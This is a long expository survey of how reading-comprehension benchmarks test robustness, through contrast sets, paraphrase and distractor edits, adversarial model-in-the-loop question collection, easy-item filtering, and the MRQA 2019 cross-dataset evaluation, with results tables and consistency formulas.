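Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that dataset makers add contrast sets to their test data. A contrast set is a test item together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the abilities that the dataset is supposed to test.
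2. Draw some items from the test set.
3. Have an expert make small edits to each item that target those abilities, without checking how any model responds.
4. Record the type of each edit and the new right answer.
5. Give a system credit for a set only if it gets the original and every edited version right.

The edits are small so that the artefacts stay in place while the right answer changes. For example, a system that always picks the event named first in the question will correctly answer "the Moon landing" to the museum question. If an edit changes the word "first" in the question to "last", the system gives the same answer, which is now wrong.

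Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. One was DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting and calculating with numbers from Wikipedia paragraphs about wars, census results and American football games. DROP has several artefacts. The most common answer to its "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph. Many questions also need less reasoning than DROP's creators intended.

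The team made three types of edit to DROP:

- **Adding reasoning steps.** Many football questions already needed several steps, such as finding two touchdowns and subtracting their lengths. The editors added similar steps to questions about wars and census results.
- **Inverting the meaning.** They changed "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier", and turned questions about how many countries did something into questions about which countries did.
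- **Reordering events.** For questions about which of two events came first, they swapped the events in the question, swapped them in the passage, or swapped their dates.

Swapping the dates is the only one of these edits that changes which event came first. Swapping the order of the events in the question or the passage leaves the answer the same, but it still catches a system that relies on that order. The museum question with an added step would be a poor choice for DROP because a system could guess its answer, two. An editor could fix this by also changing the founding date to 1976.

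### Consistency and the size of a set

Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a system gets every item right. Suppose there are N sets, and let rᵢⱼ be 1 if the system answers item j of set i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If set i has n items, then

consistency = (1/N) × Σᵢ (rᵢ₁ × rᵢ₂ × … × rᵢₙ)

A single mistake makes the product for that set zero. For DROP, where an answer can be partly right, Gardner and colleagues counted it as right if its F1 was above 0.8.

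This measure depends heavily on set size. If a system gets each item right with probability p and its errors are independent, it passes a set of n items with probability pⁿ. A system with 80% accuracy would pass 64% of sets of two, about 51% of sets of three and 26% of sets of six. A consistency of 51% may therefore mean only that the system is 80% accurate and the sets have three items.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, and consistency can show how they are distributed. Suppose every set has an original question and one edited version with a different answer, and three systems each get half of all the items right, so their average accuracy is the same. A system with independent errors passes 25% of the sets. A system that always ignores the edit gives the same answer to both questions, so it passes none. A system that gets both items right in half of the sets and both wrong in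 the other half passes 50%.

### Results in 2020

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues tested a system at or near the best available. The table shows four of the reading datasets. Quoref questions require working out who or what a pronoun or similar phrase refers to, ROPES questions require applying a background text to a new situation, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions that people typed into Google. Scores on the questions are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and accuracy for BoolQ. The last column is a rough estimate of what consistency would be if errors were independent, based on the average set size and the scores on original and edited questions.

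| Dataset | Items per set | Original questions | Edited questions | Consistency | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 2.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 31 |
| Quoref | 2.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 26 |
| ROPES | 2.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 16 |
| BoolQ | 5.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 17 |

All four systems did much worse on the edited questions. The consistency scores are harder to interpret. BoolQ's sets contain by far the most questions, yet its system had the highest consistency, so its errors must have been concentrated in relatively few sets. But BoolQ has only 70 sets, so its consistency score has a margin of error of about 12 points. On Quoref and ROPES, consistency is close to what it would be if errors were independent, so it adds little information beyond the scores on the edited questions.

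The edited questions might be harder. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original questions and one edited version of each, avoiding items they had edited themselves. Their scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES. On Quoref, the system's score fell by 15.1 points and the researchers' by 6.8, so greater difficulty could explain almost half of the system's drop.

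The team did not report human scores for DROP, where the system's score fell most. An added reasoning step would probably make a question harder for people too, but in a sample of 100 edited DROP questions, the system did best on those with added steps (67.5 F1), worse on inverted questions (53.2) and worst on those with reordered events (47.3). Reordering should make little difference to a careful reader, so this suggests the system relied on the order of events. The evidence is weak because only 25 of the sampled questions had reordered events.

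### Rewording a question

Earlier studies had tested whether systems were too sensitive to wording. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched automatically for rewordings that cause mistakes. They paraphrased questions by translating them into another language and back, kept the paraphrases that turned a right answer into a wrong one, and generalised these into find-and-replace rules. On SQuAD, changing "What is" to "What's" and making similar contractions made 1% of BiDAF's right answers wrong, and doubling the question mark made 3% wrong. Adding a second question mark to "How long is the Rhine?" changed BiDAF's answer from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000".

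These percentages are small, even though the researchers searched for harmful rules. They also counted only right answers that became wrong, so the overall score may have fallen by less if some wrong answers became right.

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, compared ordinary and misleading paraphrases of SQuAD questions. They generated the ordinary paraphrases with a neural network and kept 1,062 that two people judged equivalent to the original. They wrote the misleading ones by hand, rewording 56 questions with words that appear in the passage near a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one.

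| System | Ordinary: original F1 | Ordinary: paraphrased F1 | Misleading: original F1 | Misleading: paraphrased F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 63.2 |
| DrQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 73.5 | 81.6 | 38.3 |

One passage says that episodes of *Doctor Who* "have been televised since 1963" and that filming for high-definition television began with a 2009 special. A system correctly answered "2009" when asked in what year the programme began being shown in HDTV, but answered "1963" when asked since what year it "has been televised in HDTV".

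The misleading set is small, but drops of 26 to 43 points are too large to attribute to chance. They are good evidence of word matching, because the edits kept the right answer but moved the shared words closer to a wrong one. An edit that keeps the answer can therefore reveal more than a general sensitivity to wording if the editor targets a particular shortcut.

Gan and Ng also retrained the systems with 25,000 automatically generated misleading paraphrases. BERT's score on the misleading questions rose from 63.2 to 73.9, and its score on SQuAD's development set fell by only half a point. BERT still did much worse on the misleading questions than on their original versions.

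### Follow-up questions

Another way to vary a question is to ask a second one whose answer is implied by the first question and its answer. If Zhenjin died in 1285, the answer to "Who died in 1285?" should include Zhenjin. In *Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019), a program generated follow-up questions like this for 73% of SQuAD. One system correctly answered "1285" when asked when Zhenjin died, but "Kublai" when asked who died in 1285. The passage says that Zhenjin "died before Kublai in 1285", so Kublai is the name closest to the date.

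The four systems answered 71–73% of the follow-ups correctly, even though an answer counted as right if it shared any word with the expected one. Ribeiro and colleagues call this figure consistency, but they included only follow-ups to questions the system had answered correctly. The figure can therefore be much higher than the share of pairs in which the system gets both questions right. For example, a system that gets 80% of the original questions right, and then 72% of the follow-ups to those, would get both right in about 58% of pairs.

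The program's follow-ups were mostly sound. Crowdworkers who saw the original question and its answer but not the passage attempted 95% of the follow-ups and got 97% of those right.

Retraining the systems on generated follow-ups raised their scores on new generated follow-ups to 79–82%. On follow-ups written by crowdworkers, however, three systems improved by only 1.6–5.2 points and the fourth did not improve. The systems seem to have learned mainly the patterns that the program uses. These patterns would be a new artefact if a dataset included generated questions in both its training and test data.

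### Results for language models since 2025

Most recent studies of language models use edits that keep the answer. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced passages in nine datasets with edited versions from Wikipedia's revision history, and kept an item only if the reference answers still appeared in the text. Models fine-tuned on SQuAD, such as BERT, lost at most 1.5% of their overall scores.

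The team then assembled a harder set of 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 items that the older models had failed after the edit. GPT-4o scored 93.2% with the original passages and 85.9% with the revised ones, or 17 fewer correct answers. But some of the edits may have made the reference answer wrong. When people checked 210 of the older models' failures on SQuAD 2.0, they could still find the right answer in only 86% of them. If the same were true of the harder set, about 33 of its questions would be faulty, more than enough to explain GPT-4o's lower score.

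Wu and colleagues also tested 13 open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on datasets where they had not selected the items for difficulty. The average relative drop was 3.9% on BoolQ, 4.7% on HotpotQA and 22.2% on DROP. The result on DROP could mean that calculation makes models less reliable. But many DROP answers are numbers that a reader has to work out, so an answer may no longer be right even if the same number appears in the revised passage.

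Rewording multiple-choice questions also lowers scores. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a language model write five paraphrases of almost 53,000 questions from six datasets. They gave all the versions to 34 models. On average, a model's answer changed between versions for 15–30% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but their ranking barely changed.

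RACE was one of the six datasets, but it probably did not test reading here. The published prompt has a place for the question and options but not for the passage. The best model scored 74% on RACE, well below what Eltahir and colleagues' models scored with the passages.

Lunardi and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same answer to every version of a question, whether or not it was right. More accurate models were more consistent among larger models (a correlation of 0.79) but less consistent among smaller ones (−0.51). A model that always picks the first option would be perfectly consistent, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

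Tests that don't include a passage also suggest that sensitivity to wording varies between models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% when questions were paraphrased and to 54.5% when they referred to things indirectly. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed with indirect references, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models usually cope better with paraphrases but still give inconsistent answers.

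Irrelevant text can cause mistakes too. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant passage to questions from a graduate economics exam, which made 37 of 38 models less accurate. Models that reasoned before answering were no less affected. Any such comparison should run the unedited test twice, to measure how much the answers vary between identical runs.

### Expert labour and automatic edits

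Gardner and colleagues report that editing took one to three minutes per example for most of the ten datasets, or 17–50 hours for 1,000 examples. For DROP, three people produced and checked 947 edited questions in about 16 hours. For Quoref, four people needed 35 hours for 700 questions. This is much less work than building a dataset, but the editors need to know exactly what the dataset should test.

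Automatic edits cost much less but contain many more mistakes. Gan and Ng asked crowdworkers to rate 3,000 generated paraphrases. The crowdworkers judged the meaning unchanged in 78.1% of ratings and the English fluent in 78.6%. These errors accumulate within a contrast set. If 20% of edits have a wrong reference answer, even a perfect reader would be marked wrong on at least one item in 36% of sets with two edits.

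Cho and colleagues' study shows how large this problem can be. They applied 36 kinds of automatic edit in about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, across four language tasks. The tests needed no reference answers because each checked only whether two answers were similar or different, as the edit required. On SQuAD 2.0, the models failed 12% of the tests. But the team checked 937 failures from all four tasks by hand and found that only about 60% were real. If that rate holds for SQuAD 2.0, the true failure rate is nearer 7%. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a follow-up article, explains that an edit can accidentally change the meaning, and that it is often hard to tell automatically whether two answers mean the same thing.

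Programs are especially bad at making edits that change the answer. Across the four tasks, the models failed 27% of Cho and colleagues' tests with antonyms and 19% of those with synonyms. Replacing a word with its antonym often leaves the right answer unchanged, so the antonym failures don't necessarily show that the models are insensitive to meaning. If "main hall" becomes "minor hall" in the museum passage, Ada Brandt is still the founder, and a model that answers correctly would fail the test. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the easier edits to programs and using people's time for edits that change the answer. This seems sensible as long as people also check the automatic edits.

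### What a contrast set can establish

Each contrast set is specific to one dataset. The edits to DROP target reasoning with numbers, while those to Quoref include putting extra sentences between a pronoun and the name it refers to. BoolQ's questions come from ordinary searches, so there is no clear list of abilities to target. Because the edits and set sizes differ, consistency scores of 39.0 on DROP and 29.9 on Quoref don't show which ability a system lacks more.

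Gardner and colleagues advise publishing contrast sets at the same time as a new dataset, because editors who already know where existing models fail may favour edits that exploit those failures. They also kept the sets out of the training data because a system could learn the editing patterns, much as a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 can learn that "never" signals an unanswerable question.

Even a well-made contrast set can only show that a system fails. Gardner and colleagues point out that editors cannot cover every possible variation of an item, so passing a set does not prove that the system has the ability being tested. For example, a program could correctly answer every version of the museum question in the table above by looking for the year in the same sentence as each event, then comparing or subtracting the two years as the question requires. But if the passage said that Brandt founded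 the museum "two years after the Moon landing", the program would find no year for the founding and could not answer.

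## Questions written to defeat a model, and the removal of easy ones

Some dataset makers use a model's mistakes to decide which questions to keep, whereas Gardner and colleagues' editors wrote their contrast sets without checking how any model responded. One method is to filter an existing dataset by removing the questions that a simple rule or a model gets right. Another is model-in-the-loop collection, in which a model answers questions as people write them, and only the questions it gets wrong go into the dataset. Both methods make a test harder, but part of the added difficulty can come from faulty questions or from the quirks of one model.

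### Distractor sentences

An early attempt to make SQuAD harder changed the passages and left the questions alone. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. They give the example "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" The procedure has four steps:

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else, by swapping names and numbers for similar ones and other words for their antonyms: "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
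2. It picks a false answer of a suitable type, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

The program then tries every remaining version of the added sentence on the system being tested and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Across 16 systems, the average F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four systems that Jia and Liang examined more closely, when an added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time. This is strong evidence that the systems were matching words.

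People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but only 27.3% of their new mistakes came from the added sentence. Most of the others were ordinary slips, which the procedure selected by keeping the worst of five attempts. If people slip on 5% of questions for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least one slip in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In a fairer comparison, Jia and Liang added one approved sentence at random, and people scored 89.2 while the systems averaged 46.6.

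A second method searched for the ten words, usually gibberish, that most confused a particular system. It lowered the average F1 of four systems to 6.7. But the words that reduced one system to 7.6 left the other three at 54.1–60.9. Grammatical sentences chosen against that system were much harder for the other three, which scored 33.4–40.3. A test fitted closely to one system's errors may therefore reveal little about other systems.

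Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, which raised its score on such passages from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

### Splitting datasets into easy and hard questions

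*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) divided the questions in 12 datasets into easy and hard. A question counted as easy if a baseline model earned any points on it after seeing only its first two words, or if the answer was in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question. All other questions counted as hard. The table shows the results for five of the datasets, with F1 scores for the first three and accuracy for the multiple-choice datasets, RACE and MCTest, where guessing gives 25%.

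| Dataset | All questions | Hard questions | Share that are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 45.2 | 16% |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 40.9 | 30% |
| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 32.5 | 60% |
| RACE | 42.7 | 23.5 | 59% |
| MCTest (children's stories) | 34.3 | 4.3 | 62% |

Difficulty alone can't explain the score of 4.3% on MCTest, because random guessing would score about 25%. The model's accuracy was about the same with two words of the question as with the whole question, so it was probably giving mostly the same answers both times. Removing the questions it got right with two words therefore removed most of its right answers, including lucky guesses. Its score on the remaining hard questions was below chance in all five multiple-choice datasets.

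The researchers also read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset. In SQuAD, matching words was enough for 59% of the valid easy questions but only 22% of the valid hard ones. Hard questions needed outside knowledge more often than easy ones in 10 of the 12 datasets. But some questions were hard because they were faulty. In ARC Easy, a set of science questions paired with textbook passages, the passage did not support an answer to nine of the 30 hard questions, compared with one of the 30 easy ones.

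Sugawara and colleagues advise against simply deleting the easy questions, because this could introduce new biases. They recommend instead that dataset makers keep the two rules in mind when collecting questions.

### The "Beat the AI" collection loop

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) added model-in-the-loop collection to the SQuAD writing task. A crowdworker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer. A model trained on SQuAD then answers the question. If its answer scores above 40% F1 against the highlighted one, it counts as correct and the worker tries again. Otherwise, the question goes on to be checked.

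The team ran this loop separately with BiDAF and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions with each. Three other people attempted every question in the development and test sets, and the team discarded a question if none of the three gave the writer's answer. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

| Model in the loop | Attempts that beat it | Questions that passed the check | Human F1 | RoBERTa's F1, trained on SQuAD | RoBERTa's F1, trained on SQuAD and all three new sets |
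|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 | 64.3 | 74.1 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 | 43.5 | 65.1 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 | 26.7 | 52.7 |

Stronger models were harder to beat, and the questions that beat them were harder for people too. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written to defeat BiDAF. The new questions also relied more on paraphrasing, outside knowledge and combining facts than those in SQuAD.

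Some of the difficulty was specific to one trained copy of a model. By design, BERT had an exact match of 0 on the questions that beat it. When the team retrained it on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, its exact match on the test set was 18.9. Using several models in the loop would make a dataset less dependent on the errors of one copy.

These questions can also become outdated as models improve. After training on all the data, RoBERTa came within five points of human performance on the questions written against BiDAF. But old questions can still be useful for training. On the questions written against it, RoBERTa scored 22.1 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, 39.9 after 10,000 written against BiDAF, and 41.0 after 10,000 written against RoBERTa itself.

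RoBERTa did worse on SQuAD after training on harder questions. Its F1 was 82.8 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, but 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1 after training on questions written to defeat BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa respectively. However, the new questions came from different workers under different conditions, so this comparison cannot show that writing questions against a model caused the drop.

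### The 2021 randomised study

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups to isolate the effect of having a model in the loop. One group tried to write questions that fooled the model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model involved. In total, 741 people wrote questions.

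All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. They wrote five questions per passage for a base payment of $0.75. Workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model answered incorrectly, so they could double their pay. The two models had trained on 23,100 items from Natural Questions. A fourth group of workers checked about 20% of the new questions, and the researchers discarded all work by anyone with an error rate of 20% or more. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

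The researchers then made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the passages where at least one question had fooled BERT. If two of the five questions on a passage had fooled it, for example, the sets contained:

- **Successful questions:** those two questions.
- **Random adversarial questions:** two of the same five questions, chosen at random.
- **Standard questions:** two random questions on the same passage by workers with no model.

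The three sets therefore have the same number of questions on each passage. The researchers also collected three similar sets with ELECTRA, each with about 14,600 questions. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on every set. They then tested the trained models on Bartolo and colleagues' three adversarial sets and on 12 outside datasets from the MRQA 2019 shared task, which include news, biomedical questions, trivia and school exams. The table averages the published exact-match scores of models trained on the sets collected with BERT.

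| Model | Training questions | Three adversarial sets | Twelve outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Successful | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| BERT | Random adversarial | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| BERT | Standard | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| ELECTRA | Successful | 20.6 | 29.5 |
| ELECTRA | Random adversarial | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| ELECTRA | Standard | 20.6 | 35.9 |
| RoBERTa | Successful | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| RoBERTa | Random adversarial | 33.5 | 42.6 |
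| RoBERTa | Standard | 24.3 | 43.9 |

Training on questions from workers who tried to fool BERT usually helped on the adversarial sets, most clearly for RoBERTa. On the outside datasets, all three models had their best average scores after training on standard questions. On the biomedical questions, for example, BERT scored 35.1 after training on standard questions and 23.5 after training on questions that had fooled BERT. The main exception was DROP, which was also built with a model in the loop. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on DROP after training on a random sample of the adversarial questions and 24.4 after training on standard ones.

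Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. The gains on the adversarial sets fit this conclusion, since random adversarial questions helped at least as much as those that fooled the model. On the outside datasets, however, most of the loss seems to come from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. RoBERTa's average there was 1.3 points lower with random adversarial questions than with standard ones, and another 4.6 points lower with only those that fooled the model.

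Adding the new questions to the original training data did not remove the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the outside datasets after training on the original 23,100 items alone. Adding standard questions raised this to 47.7, but adding questions that had fooled a model lowered it to 42.2.

One reason may be that the successful questions covered a narrower range. BERT was apparently good with dates, so workers asked about them less often. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the successful ones. Errors in the reference answers may also have contributed.

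### Training data and test data

Comparing models' scores on other datasets gives evidence of a dataset's value for training. Training on unusual questions may make a model worse at ordinary ones, but the unusual questions could still make a good test. The effect of training also matters less for general language models, which often answer a dataset's questions without having trained on it.

In the study, RoBERTa trained on standard questions had an exact-match score of 74.4 on new standard questions, 67.0 on a random sample of questions written to fool BERT, and 42.9 on questions that did fool it. Trying to fool BERT therefore made the questions only slightly harder for RoBERTa, but keeping only the successful ones made the test much harder. A lower score does not show that the test measures reading better. The model may lack a skill that a question requires, or the reference answer may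 be wrong.

### Why selection concentrates errors

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly, missing 95. If it never gives the wrong reference answer, it is also marked wrong on all 50 faulty questions. Keeping only the questions marked wrong leaves 145, of which 50, or 34%, are faulty, so a perfect reader would score only 66%.

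If e is the original share of faulty questions and a is the model's accuracy on the sound ones, the faulty share after selection is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

With e at 5%, a better model makes the problem worse:

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Questions kept out of 1,000 | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 430 | 12% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 98% | 69 | 72% |

If a worker highlights the wrong answer, a model-in-the-loop project counts the model's correct answer as a failure. Paying workers a bonus each time they fool the model also gives them a reason to write ambiguous questions.

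Results from real datasets are consistent with this. In "Beat the AI", the share of questions that failed the human check rose from 12% with BiDAF to 17% with RoBERTa. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, when they filtered two natural language inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI. Five annotators had labelled each item, and the stronger the model used as a filter, the less the annotators agreed on the items that remained. Some of these items may be difficult rather than faulty, and agreement alone cannot distinguish the two.

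Checking the answers before selection works better than using a stronger model. If only 1% of the original questions were faulty, about 9% of those left by the 90% model would be faulty, instead of 34%. But Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that removing every question people disagree on also removes some valid hard ones.

### The dispute over adversarial benchmarks

Supporters of model-in-the-loop collection point out that fixed benchmarks stop being useful once the best models reach the top scores. Dynabench, a platform for this kind of collection, was designed to address both this problem and artefacts. People can write new questions whenever a stronger model appears, so the benchmark stays hard.

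Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept that the old benchmarks are inadequate but argue that collecting a model's failures does not fix them. A test of reading should cover everything the task requires. If the model in the loop handles dates well, questions about dates tend to disappear, and a new model that is bad at dates is not penalised for it.

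They also warn that the method rewards models for differing from the one used to select the questions, rather than for being better. Suppose models A and B each get 80% of 1,000 ordinary questions right, and their errors are independent. On a test made up of the 200 questions A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B 80%. A third model with independent errors and only 70% accuracy on the ordinary questions would score 70%, far above A.

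Gardner and colleagues also objected that the questions may reflect the quirks of the model they were written against. The best measurement of this effect in reading comprehension comes from Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write multiple-choice questions either normally or to fool a model called UnifiedQA. Workers trying to fool the model could still submit a question after three failed attempts, so the model's score on these questions did not fall to zero.

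| | Standard questions | Adversarial questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA (in the loop) | 72.4% | 27.1% | 45.3 |
| Average of eight other models | 81.6% | 67.4% | 14.2 |
| People | 89.0% | 85.7% | 3.3 |

These results give each side some support. Models that had no part in collecting the questions scored lower on them, and their scores fell much more than people's did. But UnifiedQA lost over three times as many points as the other models, so comparing its score with theirs would be unfair.

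Filtering out easy items has a similar effect. Phang and colleagues tested a method that trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the items, removes the items that most classifiers get right, and repeats. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI development set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Nearly every model ranked lower on data filtered using its own representations, usually by several places, and none ranked higher.

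The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter, partly because scores on the filtered MNLI and SNLI items were so close, at about 35–45%, that a few answers could change a model's rank. On the two multiple-choice datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher. The team also tested the "Beat the AI" questions and found signs that they were especially hard for the models in the loop, but had too few such models to be sure. More recently, Ovcharov's filter for guessable legal questions also worked much better against the model used to find them than against GPT-5.6.

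The critics are right that a set of one model's failures should not be the only test of reading, or be used to rank that model against others. Such a set is more useful alongside an unfiltered test, which shows whether models can still do what the selection removed. Using several models to select the questions would reduce the unfairness to any one of them, but Phang and colleagues note that it would not solve annotator disagreement. They advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model that helped to make it.

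### Harder passages do not make harder questions

The 2022 study tested whether choosing harder passages would avoid these problems, using 4,340 questions on passages from seven sources, including children's stories, magazine articles, Wikipedia and graduate admission exams. The researchers measured difficulty as the gap between human accuracy and the average accuracy of the eight models.

Passage length was almost uncorrelated with the gap between human and model accuracy (0.01). Reading level had a very weak negative correlation (−0.08), so harder passages went with slightly smaller gaps. On questions whose answers people agreed on, the gap was 21.1 points for the children's stories, 14.8 for the graduate exams and 11.0 for the magazine articles. People may make more mistakes on complex passages, which would narrow the gap even if the questions were no easier for models. But Sugawara and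 colleagues found similar trends when they used human accuracy alone to measure difficulty.

The source of a passage affected the types of question people wrote about it. Exam passages and magazine articles led to more questions about logic, while stories led to more about time and place. Writing questions to defeat a model instead concentrated them on a few types, such as "how many" and "which of the following is correct". The researchers therefore recommend choosing passages for variety rather than difficulty.

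## The MRQA 2019 task and evaluation across datasets

Choosing varied passages makes a single dataset broader, but the same people still write all the questions under the same instructions. Cross-dataset evaluation tests a system on datasets other than those its developers trained or tuned it on, so the question writers and instructions vary too. Sen and Saffari did this with five datasets, and the MRQA 2019 shared task, a competition between research teams, used 18.

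### Why some shortcuts carry over

A shortcut works only where its artefact is present. Matching words works well on SQuAD because its question writers tended to reuse the passage's wording. Someone who has never seen the museum passage might instead type "harlow flight museum architect" into a search engine. "Architect" isn't in the passage, and the other three words match the sentence about Ada Brandt, so a system that matches words will probably name the wrong person.

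But suppose the search is "who started harlow flight museum". The system can find the right sentence by matching the same three words, and Ada Brandt is the only person in it. The system would score well on a second dataset full of questions like this, whether or not it understood "started". Good results on another dataset therefore don't rule out a shortcut, though poor results can reveal one.

Existing datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, trained separate copies of RoBERTa on SQuAD and five other datasets. They tested each copy on SQuAD questions and compared its accuracy on those a known shortcut could solve with its accuracy on those it couldn't. The shortcuts included choosing an answer close to the question's words and choosing the first name or date of the expected type. The copy trained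 on SQuAD lost an average of 3.2% of its accuracy on questions the shortcut couldn't solve. Copies trained on NewsQA and Natural Questions lost about the same. Those trained on TriviaQA and on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with search results as passages, lost 15–16%. These figures may overstate the reliance on shortcuts, because questions that no shortcut solves may be harder in other ways.

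### The design of MRQA 2019

Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, describe how they converted 18 datasets to one format and divided them into three groups:

| Group | Datasets | What the teams received |
|---|---|---|
| Training | SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions | Training and development questions |
| Known test datasets | BioASQ (biomedical abstracts), DROP, DuoRC (film plots), RACE, RelationExtraction (questions from templates), TextbookQA (school science) | Development questions only |
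| Hidden test datasets | BioProcess (a biology textbook), ComplexWebQuestions, MCTest, QAMR (single sentences), QAST (lecture transcripts), TREC | Nothing, not even the names |

Teams could not train on any other question-answering data. In five of the 12 test datasets, the questions came from people or programs working independently of the passage. The final score was the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the 12 datasets, so the 219 questions from BioProcess counted as much as the 1,500 or so from most of the others.

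### Results in 2019

Ten teams entered. The table shows F1 scores for some of the systems, including two baselines that the organisers built from BERT. The first column of scores is for new questions from the training datasets.

| System | Training datasets | Known test datasets | Hidden test datasets | All 12 test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi (Apple) | 82.3 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
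| BERT-Large baseline | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| BERT-Base baseline | 74.7 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 58.5 |
| HierAtt (Alexandria University) | 71.1 | 50.5 | 61.7 | 56.1 |

D-Net, the winner, scored 7.2 points higher on the hidden datasets than on the known ones, and the BERT-Large baseline scored 8.7 points higher. The hidden datasets included children's stories and questions about single sentences, which are probably easier to read than the film plots and exam texts in the known datasets.

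Comparing D-Net with the BERT-Large baseline is a fairer test of whether the development questions helped. D-Net closed 27% of the gap between the baseline's score and a perfect score on the known datasets, and 29% on the hidden ones. There is no sign that Baidu had tuned D-Net too closely to the known datasets.

Systems that did well on the training datasets also did well on the others. Among the 11 systems with published scores, only three of the 55 possible pairs changed order between the training datasets and the 12 test datasets. Kendall's τ, a common measure of agreement between rankings, puts this on a scale from −1 to 1:

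τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Here τ is (52 − 3)/55, or 0.89. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a framework for assessing benchmarks, counts anything above 0.7 as high agreement.

The choice of language model seems to have mattered more than any attempt to remove patterns specific to particular datasets. The top four systems all used XLNet, a newer model than BERT. Another team trained its system so that a second network could not identify a question's source dataset from the system's internal representations, but this improved on the BERT-Large baseline by only 0.4 points.

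### What the extra datasets added

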